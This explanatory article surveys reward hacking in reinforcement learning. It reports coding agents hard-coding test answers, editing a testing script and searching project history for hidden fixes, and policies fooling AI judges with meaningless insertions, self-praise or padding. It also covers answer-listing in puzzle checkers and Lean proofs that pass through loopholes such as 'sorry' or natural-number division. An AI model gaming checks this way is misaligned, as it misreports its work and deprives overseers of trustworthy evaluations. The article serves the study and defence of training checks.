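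OpenAI selected tasks that its model had trouble with, so the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark must be lower than 59.4% unless the easier tasks are flawed just as often. But the roughly 82 flawed tasks it found already make up 16% of the benchmark. METR, by contrast, assumed in its main analysis that any patch failing the tests would also fail review. It had found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 issues, but hadn't selected those patches at random. If the tests rejected more good patches than METR assumed, the true gap between tests and maintainers would be somewhat smaller.

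A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the answer. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions, evidently because they had been trained on them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the instruction didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had information about the parameter from a later version of the software.

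OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an AI-assisted review found faults in 27% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, and human engineers found faults in 34%. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are faulty, passing every sound task would give a score of only 70%, so the best model must also have passed faulty tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

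Some of those passes may come from tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes through. Human reviewers called this the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. The true figure could be higher because OpenAI chose which tasks to examine using records of failed attempts, which are better at exposing tests that reject good work than tests that accept bad work.

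### Matching short answers

Checking can go wrong even for mathematics problems with a single answer, which look much easier. Many training runs use handwritten rules to compare the final answer with the stored one, and these rules may treat 0.5π and 90° as different angles, or three hours and 180 minutes as different lengths of time.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, tested three widely used sets of answer-matching rules on four collections of training problems. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference, and these closely matched human annotators' verdicts on a sample of 200. More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% in the worst collection. They also rejected a larger share of stronger models' correct answers, partly because only those models solve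 the problems whose answers are complicated to write. The false-negative rate can therefore rise as training improves the model, so it is risky to measure the rate once and use it as a fixed correction.

A language model can recognize equivalent answers that the rules miss. Huang and colleagues had the rules judge each answer first and a model recheck only the rejections. This raised recall by about three points and kept precision above 98%. The overall precision makes the model look more accurate than it was, because it includes the easy cases the rules had already accepted. On the rejected answers, one of the better general-purpose models had a precision of 79%, so about one in five of those it accepted were wrong.

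In training, some hybrids improved the policy's accuracy by more than three points over rules alone. Others failed because the policy learned to fool the checking model. Huang and colleagues had trained one of the checkers for this job, and it classified ordinary answers more accurately than comparable models they hadn't trained, but it was easier to exploit. During the policy's training, the rewards it gave rose above what GPT-4o's verdicts justified. Huang and colleagues then inserted meaningless material, such as blank or garbled characters, into wrong answers, and most of the model-based checkers accepted some of these answers. Models that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict were more easily fooled than models that gave only a verdict.

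Choosing between the two methods therefore means choosing between different errors. A policy can usually adapt to strict rules by writing answers in the expected format. A meaningless insertion that fools a model-based checker may work on every problem, and training spreads tricks of that kind most easily. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes looking for such weaknesses before training by sending the checker many deliberately faulty outputs. This takes few resources, but a checker that passes may still have weaknesses that the faulty outputs didn't expose.

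### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

A checker can judge every answer correctly and still accept work that doesn't do the intended task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles about trains in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. The model receives facts about each train's cars, such as their colours, and a label for the train, either eastbound or westbound. It has to write a general rule that explains the labels. Many different rules can be correct, so the usual checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the resulting labels with the true ones, rather than comparing the rule itself with a stored one.

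In the smallest example, train0 is eastbound and has a red car called car0, while train1 is westbound and has a blue car called car1. The intended rule is that trains with a red car are eastbound. But a model can also pass the check by stating that train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound, without giving a rule that explains why.

Helff and colleagues expose this by checking the same output on a second version of the puzzle, in which every train and car has a new name and everything else stays the same. Train0 becomes t1, car0 becomes c1, and so on:

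| The model's output | Original puzzle | Renamed puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| A train is eastbound if it has a red car | Passes | Passes, because t1 still has a red car |
| Train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound | Passes | Fails, because there is no train0 |
| A train is eastbound if it has car0 | Passes | Fails, because there is no car0 |

The last output looks like a rule but is actually a list. GPT-5 produced a longer version that names one car after another. Renaming detects such lists without a person or an AI judge having to read the output.

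The researchers gave 1,000 puzzles to a range of models and counted the outputs that passed the original check but failed the renamed one. On the 250 hardest puzzles, the results included:

| Model | Puzzles solved with a real rule | Outputs that depended on names | Approximate accepted-error share under the original check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 35% |
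| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 96% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 | 0% |

Someone using the original check would have concluded that GPT-5 nano could solve about three quarters of these puzzles. Longer reasoning also made the problem worse. Across all 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 mini produced no such outputs at low effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort.

Helff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. None of the models trained without it listed labels, but neither did two of the OLMo models trained with it, and the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Their better evidence is a controlled experiment in which they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the original check and the other with the renamed check. When the original check was the reward, scores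 on the two checks rose together until about step 250. Then the original score kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. When the renamed check was the reward, the two scores stayed together.

Renaming doesn't catch every list. A model could list the eastbound trains by describing each one's particular combination of colours and lengths, and the list would pass both checks because it contains no names. A limit on the length of the rule would exclude many such lists. The small difference between the scores in the second run doesn't show that the model avoided them, since they raise both scores equally.

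The same idea can be useful for ordinary programs. Shuffling a list doesn't change its median, and adding 10 to every number raises the median by 10. A checker can test whether a program's outputs follow both rules without knowing the correct medians, and a program that only stores the answers to three test lists would almost certainly fail. Such rules are hard to find for a bug fix in a large project, where nobody may know which changes should leave the behaviour the same.

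### Hidden tests and AI reviewers

A more common precaution is to hide some tests from the agent. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 difficult contest problems, each in a folder with tests that the agent could read and edit. They held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem. They also asked AI judges to read the final programs, and they reviewed suspicious cases themselves.

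Outright cheating was rare on the 145 properly specified problems. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote test answers into its code on three problems, OpenAI's Codex on one, and Google's Gemini CLI on none, though Gemini once edited the testing script. Claude Code more often wrote partial solutions, such as a program that searched properly for small inputs and always printed 0 for large ones. It did this on about a fifth of the problems, but most of these programs failed the visible tests.

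Gabor and colleagues concluded that hidden tests did little to help detect reward hacking. Across all the problems, 14 programs passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one, but four of these were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's partial solutions passed both the visible and hidden tests, because both sets came from the problem's original tests, which covered too narrow a range of inputs.

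The hidden tests look more useful as part of a reward, though. Of the 70 programs by Claude Code that passed the visible tests on properly specified problems, nine were partial, dishonest, too slow or otherwise wrong. The hidden tests rejected six of those nine, which reduced the share of accepted programs that were wrong from 13% to 5%. The reward doesn't have to distinguish honest errors from dishonest ones. But once hidden tests affect the reward, a policy can learn from their results without seeing the tests, just as policies learned to begin answers with "Certainly". The hidden tests then no longer provide independent evidence about the result of training.

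The AI judges recognized reward hacking well on properly specified problems. GPT-5 missed none of the known cases and raised one false alarm, but the whole evaluation had only 12 known cases, and the programs were short. Gabor and colleagues note that METR's monitoring of GPT-5 on more complicated tasks missed about 17% of cases and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the rest. They also didn't train any policy against the judges, so their results don't show whether such training would make the judges unreliable, as it often did with the checkers in the mathematics experiments.

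The remaining nine problems had faulty tests. For one of them, any pair of numbers with a certain property was a correct answer. In one test case, every pair whose second number was 1 qualified, but the test accepted only (20250126, 1). Codex hard-coded the expected answers on four of the nine problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Some of the nine could be solved honestly, and Codex and Gemini each did so at least once. But an honest program has almost no chance of passing a test like the one above, so it is debatable whether hard-coding the answer there is misconduct. Nearly every program that passed such a test would have hard-coded the answer, so training on these tests would reinforce hard-coding. Overly strict tests can therefore teach a policy to cheat, as well as reject its correct solutions.

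### Searching for an answer that isn't there

When an agent trains on real software projects, it usually can't see the tests, but the correct fix already exists and the agent may be able to find it. In 2025, the US standards institute NIST described agents that had found later versions of the code in a project's saved history, and others that had looked up benchmark answers online. To prevent this, the Qwen Team deletes history from after the fix and cuts off the internet when a task doesn't require it.

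Cleaning the training environments seems to make searching the project's history less useful to agents. In the team's cleaned environments, agents still searched it in 21% of attempts. Those attempts passed the tests 57% of the time, compared with 60% of all attempts. The lower rate doesn't prove that searching was useless, since agents may search more often when a task is hard.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested recent models in an environment with no internet access and no later versions of the code. Gui chose 20 tasks that models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, taken from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. Each model had three attempts at each task. Nearly all of the eight models in the main comparison searched for the missing answer, and at least one model did so on 18 of the 20 tasks. They typically began with an honest attempt. When they got stuck, they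 looked for a later fix in the project's records, and some then searched the rest of the machine. A ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, did nothing suspicious except on one task, where Gui considered the search a normal part of the work.

The count of suspicious searches probably includes some innocent ones, because looking at the software installed on a machine is often sensible. Gui had no human programmers to compare the models with. Gui argues that the models learned to search during training, in environments that contained the answers. This is plausible because training reinforces whatever passes the check, but testing it would require comparing models trained with and without the answers in their environments.

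Cleaning the environment still helps, because an agent can't copy a fix that has been removed. But an agent that keeps searching is likely to find any copy the developers missed, and the copied fix will pass the tests, so the Qwen Team also monitors the commands its agents run.

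## Rubrics and AI judges for work without a single right answer

Medical advice has no test suite or stored answer to check it against. Two good replies to the same patient may have almost no sentences in common, and an accurate reply may still omit the most important warning. A reward model trained on people's preferences can score such replies, but it gives only a single number, without reasons. A rubric splits the judgment into weighted criteria written for one prompt, and an AI judge decides which of them a response meets.

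### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the judge's decisions into a reward by adding up the weights:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

If the only criterion is that the final answer matches a stored one, this is the usual RLVR reward of 1 or 0. With more criteria, partial credit is possible. Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol an adult can take for a fever, and the response gives the right dose but no warning:

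| Criterion | Weight | Does the response meet it? | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the maximum daily dose and warns that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol | 5 | Only the first half | Met |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 3 | Yes | Met |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes | Met |

The response should score (3 + 2) ÷ 10, or 0.5, but it scores 1.0 because the judge wrongly credits the first criterion. If the other three responses in its GRPO group score 0.5, it gets the same large advantage as a program that is the only one in its group to pass the tests. A response that included the warning would have scored no higher.

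Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their best version, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall rating instead of using the formula. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, this version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model whose judge simply rated each response from 1 to 10. The gain was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

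Much of the benefit seems to come from the reference answers. Rubrics gave small gains over a judge that compared each response with the reference answer and had no rubric. The model trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0% on a HealthBench test, compared with 35.9% when the rubrics were written with them. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded HealthBench, so some of the improvement there may come from fitting responses to GPT-4o-mini's grading. The gain on GPQA doesn't have this problem, since its questions have fixed answers.

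### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

In May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, the company behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested how much of the improvement from rubric-based training other judges would confirm (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science prompts, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) and keeping all other training settings the same. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded responses against the same rubrics but did not affect training. The researchers used the panel's majority verdict to check both judges on responses from the model before this training. The weak judge wrongly credited 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science criteria, while the strong judge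 wrongly credited about 5% of each.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at which criteria the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They then calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

| Prompts | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

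By the end of training with the weak judge, most of what the policy appeared to be learning was wrong according to the panel. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise in medicine.

These percentages cover only newly credited criteria. Responses usually already have credit for the criteria they clearly meet, so mistakes are probably more common among the new ones. The percentage can also rise just because real improvements are running out. But the policy trained with the weak judge did get worse late in training. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Training with the weak judge was still better than no training, and stopping at step 200 would have been better still.

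The researchers used AI models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them, as in the paracetamol example. In 35%, the judge treated something as stated when the response had at most implied it. For example, a response might recommend seeing a doctor without giving the reason the criterion required. In the remaining 29%, the response was on the right topic or mentioned a related idea but didn't make the precise claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the share of each kind was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training.

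### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Consulting three leading models about every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs only the policy, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each prompt. Then they calculate how probable those responses are under the same policy, with the rubric and without it:

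gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

The gap is normally negative, because responses written to fit a rubric are more probable when the policy can see it. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. The weak judge's reward kept rising almost to the end of training, so it gave no sign of when to stop.

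The measure depends on the policy being good at following a rubric it can see. Even before training, the medical policy scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. But the gap doesn't show faults in the rubric. If following the rubric makes responses worse, a shrinking gap means the policy is learning to write worse responses even when it can't see the rubric.

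### Shortcuts that work on many prompts

Rubrics for different prompts often share generic criteria such as "well-organized". *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy could meet this criterion by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the content. This shortcut works on every prompt, like the word "Certainly" in the arithmetic experiments.

They again used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy every 20 steps on separate benchmarks. In medicine, Sonnet's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. In science, Sonnet's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much to run as GPT-4o-mini, so using it for every reward would be expensive.

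Yang and colleagues' less resource-intensive remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earns credit every time. All the responses in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison between them fair. With half the criteria ignored, Sonnet's average score late in training was 2 points higher in medicine and 7 points higher in science. The score still declined, though, and in science it fell 16 points from its peak.

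A judge's own preferences can create shortcuts too. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted preferences in a judge. Depending on the run, it gave a bonus for particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a certain layout. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, after 68 to 478 steps. It generally did so sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good responses. In the other two runs, the feature may have been too rare for training to reinforce. One model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

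Self-praise also appears when nobody has deliberately rewarded it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports that a policy trained with one existing rubric reward ended 133 of 541 responses with a summary or self-assessment, compared with 10 before training. These additions often broke the user's formatting instructions, and accuracy rose by 12 points when the check also tried each response without its first line, last line and emphasis marks. Policies trained with judges that could use tools ended only 15 to 23 responses this way. But the tools may not be the reason, because a policy trained with a second existing rubric reward did so in only 17.

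### What a better judge can't fix

Suppose the response about paracetamol now includes the warning but also falsely states that the drug is safe with any amount of alcohol. It still meets all three criteria, so even a perfect judge must give it 1.0.

Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of this problem in the medical run with the strong judge. When the panel used the rubrics to compare the trained model's responses with the original model's, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their ratings, from 1 to 7, were:

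| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics gave 90% of their weight to things a response should include and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The policy met more of the criteria for inclusion (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the criteria for avoidance (49.6%, down from 51.6%). The longer responses contained more claims, including more false ones. The strong judge still helped, since overall quality fell roughly twice as much with the weak one. The researchers didn't train with different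 weights, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) offers some support for their explanation. In that study, 33% of rubric exploits, the largest class, were responses that met the criteria but added wrong or unsafe content that no criterion covered. Developers can add penalties for such content, but only for errors that the rubric's writer anticipates.

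The panel's verdicts call for some scepticism because its members are AI judges too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 decisions in each field. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members and the strong training judge scored between 79 and 81, while the weak training judge scored 74 to 76. The panel's rejections are therefore good evidence that the weak judge was worse, but they don't establish that 15% to 28% of the strong judge's new credits were wrong. When judging without a rubric, the panel was also instructed to prefer a short accurate response to a long one with several errors. This is sensible, but it probably widened the difference between the two verdicts.

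AI judges can also share weaknesses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that models trained against judges that reason before scoring could also get high scores from stronger AI judges without giving better answers. A panel of judges from several companies is less likely to share weaknesses, but only human experts can show whether it does.

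### When the rubric rewards the wrong answer

Developers increasingly have AI models write rubrics, and some rubrics contain mistakes. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, asked eleven models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied documents couldn't answer. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents gave no such probability and reported no trials of whether the drug prevents infection. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", treating a lack of trials as proof of no effect. Another AI, instructed to exploit the rubric, answered 0.0% and scored 100 points, while an honest answer that the documents supported no estimate scored 36.

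Such attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 questions, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. The rates also depend heavily on how the researchers decide whether an answer is dishonest. For one set of 45 rubrics and answers, changing only the AI making this decision raised the rate from 33% to as much as 76%. When the rubrics followed a prepared statement of what the evidence supported, none of the 45 attacks succeeded. The attacker could read each rubric, but a policy in training normally can't and would have to find a rewarded mistake by trial and error. A more accurate judge wouldn't protect against a faulty criterion, because it would apply that criterion more reliably.

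*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing rubrics before training starts, which developers could combine with methods such as dropping random criteria during training.

### Judges that try the work out

A web page can look finished in a screenshot even though its menu doesn't open. *The Verification Horizon* describes two judges for web pages built by AI. The first reads the source code and screenshots and scores the page against a checklist averaging 26 items. On 671 tasks, it ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.91 for two versions of the judge. In individual head-to-head comparisons, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, though ties may account for part of this. Averaging over hundreds of tasks can hide these disagreements, but they would directly affect the reward in GRPO, a training method that compares single outputs.

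The second judge operates the page. An AI planner receives the checklist and information about the page, then writes a list of actions, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or scrolling. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records the result. A judge model then marks the page using the source code and frames from the recording. The planner writes the whole list at once, which takes less compute than having an agent decide each action after seeing the last result, but the planner can't follow up on anything unexpected.

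When the Qwen Team trained models with these judges, those that relied on code and screenshots rewarded padding, and the policies wrote longer and longer code. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. Extra code earns little reward from this judge if it doesn't change what happens in the browser. A policy might still learn to build only the features that the planner usually tries.

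The team also had a model build four versions of each page, then trained it on versions that the interactive judge selected. The model's score in human evaluations rose from 78 before this training to 84 after it. That comparison doesn't show how much better the interactive judge was at choosing pages than a judge that only reads.

Giving an AI judge the ability to act doesn't ensure that it will use that ability well. One study had AI agents grade whole software projects written from a description, and compared their grades with the results of existing tests. The agents often read the code without running it and passed programs that looked plausible but didn't work. Some repaired the code before grading it, which hid the faults, and others made excuses for failed tests. After successive revisions of its instructions, the judge picked the best of up to four projects 67% of the time, up from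 58%, but an even more detailed set of rules lowered this to 60%.

Even an imperfect judge of this kind was somewhat useful for selecting training data. A model trained on about 9,100 projects that the judge had approved scored 23.5 on a benchmark, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on equally many projects chosen at random. A model trained on all 19,050 projects, without filtering by the judge, scored 24.8.

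### Developers' reactions as feedback

The person who asked for the work often knows more about what they wanted than any rubric contains. The Qwen Team collected conversations in which senior software engineers at their company used a coding assistant for daily work. An AI model labelled each user reply as positive, negative or neutral towards what the assistant had just done. "No, revert it" is negative, and so is a repeated request if it shows the assistant misunderstood the first one.

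Excluding the messages that set the initial task, 76.6% of the reactions were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Developers tend to correct bad work, but they usually move on to the next request when the work is good. Under the labelling instructions, the AI also had to choose "neutral" in doubtful cases, which probably lowered the positive share. Treating silence as failure would penalize a lot of good work, and treating it as approval would reward work with faults that the developer hadn't noticed yet.

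The team avoided both by using neutral passages as examples to imitate. A training method called Span-KTO made the assistant's actions more likely if they had drawn a positive reaction and less likely if they had drawn a negative one. The resulting model solved 59.8% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, versus 54.2% for a model trained to imitate all the conversations equally. On one of the company's own benchmarks, the rate rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. In a simpler method that only changed the weight of each passage, leaving out the negative passages lowered average performance from 41.8% to 37.2%, which suggests that even work that annoys a developer contains a lot of useful code.

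These reactions are probably better evidence than the thumbs-up ratings behind the GPT-4o update, because a developer soon finds out if the code won't run. But a security flaw may go unnoticed until long after the conversation ends. The training used recorded conversations, so the policy couldn't try new behaviour and learn which kinds drew fewer complaints. If developers ran that loop continuously, the policy might learn to avoid complaints by hiding its failures, as the agent that installed graphics drivers did.

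### Judges for robots

Checking a robot's work also raises physical problems. A trial takes time and can damage equipment, and the checker may see the result only through a camera. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 checkers, including people, written rules, trained AI judges and signals from the robot's own model, such as its uncertainty. Among these, checkers that use fewer resources and run more often generally give weaker evidence of success.

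In simulation, a rule can use the exact position of every object to check, with very little computation, whether a cup has reached the shelf. Policies trained with such rules have reached near-perfect success on standard tasks. But a rule that checks only the final position would also accept a robot that knocked over everything else on the way. Outside simulation, the position has to come from sensors, so developers often use AI models that evaluate video instead. These models can be useful. One system that learned partly from its own trials and human corrections more than doubled its throughput on its hardest household tasks and roughly halved its failures. But the video models also make mistakes that people easily avoid, such as accepting a failed attempt to open a drawer.

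Researchers usually test these judges on a fixed set of recordings, which reveals little about what happens once a policy trains against them. Wan and colleagues call it a "largely undeveloped" question how far a robot policy can train against a learned judge before the judge's score stops reflecting how well the policy does the task. They found no shared benchmark for comparing how easily policies can exploit different judges. For evidence, they had to rely on work on language models, including the Scale AI study.

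They suggest scoring a policy before and after training, both with its training judge and with a panel of judges that it never trained against:

share of the gain confirmed = gain according to the panel ÷ gain according to the training judge

A value of 1 means that the panel confirms the whole improvement, and a negative value means that the panel judged the policy to have got worse while its reward rose. The published simulators and training programs are enough to run this test. The panel would need different views of the scene as well as different models, or it could make the same mistake as the people who judged the robot hand.

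## Machine-checked proofs and rewards for each step

An AI judge has to interpret what it reads, and a policy can learn to exploit its interpretations. Mathematical proofs can be checked more strictly. A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs in a formal language, where every inference must follow fixed rules. In Lean, which Anthropic and OpenAI use for their mathematical results, the writer states the theorem formally and then writes a script of instructions called tactics, such as simplifying an equation or splitting a problem into cases. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Lean runs the script to build a complete proof object, which a small program called the kernel then checks. A faulty tactic can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel rejects the resulting proof object.

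If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms the proof uses. A confident tone or a long explanation doesn't affect the result, which is a large advantage in a reward. But the kernel can't check whether the formal statement is what the writer meant to prove.

### Ways around the kernel

A Lean proof can pass with a gap in it, because Lean lets writers fill the gap with the placeholder "sorry", which it treats as an extra axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends listing the axioms behind a theorem and checking that only Lean's three standard ones appear. The reference puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones. For high-stakes cases, it recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes the theorem statement in a separate file, and comparator builds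 the submitted proof in isolation, rechecks it with the kernel and confirms that it proves that exact statement. The reference's examples of high-stakes cases are proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards, which create an incentive to cheat similar to the one in reinforcement learning.

The kernel can also have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes one that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026. A malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem follows, and comparator didn't prevent this. A separately written checker, nanoda, didn't have the same bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, showed that one proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda, since fixed. In training, this would be about the worst kind of error for a checker to accept, because the same trick would work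 on every theorem. A weak policy would be unlikely to find it by chance, but a policy that can write millions of lines of Lean might.

Claude wrote about 13 million lines in 2026 to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked for cheating by having an AI agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent returned roughly 100 lines, few enough for a person to read. Checking the proof in Lean required a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Xena, a project that teaches mathematicians Lean. Checks of that size are impractical for a training run that needs millions of verdicts.

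### A hard conjecture with a trivial proof

The Erdős–Straus conjecture, which dates from 1948, concerns fractions. It holds that for every whole number n from 2 upwards, there are positive whole numbers x, y and z such that

4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z

For n = 5, one solution is 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Nobody found a general proof for decades. But if someone types this formula into Lean and declares all four variables to be natural numbers, Lean uses natural-number division, which rounds down, so 4/5 and 1/2 both become 0. For every n above 4, x = y = z = 2 now works, because the equation becomes 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. The three remaining cases are just as easy, with 2 = 1 + 1 + 0 for n = 2 and 1 = 1 + 0 + 0 for n = 3 or 4.

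The kernel is right to accept this proof, since the formal statement is true. But if the intended task was to prove the conjecture, the kernel has accepted a proof that doesn't do the task. Other Lean conventions can cause the same problem. For example, dividing by zero gives 0, as does subtracting 1 from 0 in the natural numbers. These conventions save writers from stating many tedious conditions, and they are harmless when the formal statement accounts for them.

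A mistake in stating a theorem can also make it false. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. No output can pass, so the prompt provides no training signal. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy does more damage in training because it rewards the wrong work.

Whoever writes a proof can also change the definitions. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny Lean files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Listing the axioms exposed two of the tricks, and replaying the proof with a checker exposed another. Three files with altered definitions or types passed every automatic check, including nanoda's, and only someone who read the statement and its definitions could catch them. A developer can prevent these tricks by writing the statement and definitions in advance, but a policy that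 chooses its own statements can choose easy ones.

### What people had to read for VP ≠ VNP

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s. The result concerns two numbers calculated from a square table. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables too, the permanent is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. Determinants can be calculated efficiently, but Claude proved that the number of additions and multiplications required for permanents eventually exceeds any polynomial in the size of the table. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives a lower bound of 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) for an n-by-n table, where Ω means "at least some constant times".

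Claude's paper is 70 pages, and the Lean version has 73,000 lines. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, points out that Lean verified every inference but that people still had to check that the formal theorem, its assumptions and its definitions matched the paper.

This takes much less work than reading the proof, but it requires some expertise. For example, the theorem is about algebraic circuits, which are calculations that can reuse an intermediate result any number of times. If the formal definition allowed each result to be used only once, the proof would cover a more restricted kind of calculation and establish less. A reader also has to check which number systems the theorem covers. In a system where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate. A correct theorem must exclude such systems, but it shouldn't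 exclude the ordinary numbers.

How much people must read depends more on the statement than on the length of the proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic reports that people wrote no Lean except a one-line statement of the goal, and comparator confirmed that the result matched the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check. By contrast, another AI company formalized the classification of finite simple groups in 2026, and a Xena post estimates that stating that theorem takes about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. According to the post, the existence of a proof is by far the best evidence that this statement is right. A proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, but weaker evidence against mistakes that would make it easier to prove.

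Sometimes the Lean code doesn't contain the main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of those 290 never states the paper's main result. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. The code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, for example, proves one of the paper's corollaries. Anyone who rewarded a model for "a paper with Lean code that compiles" would have accepted all of these papers.

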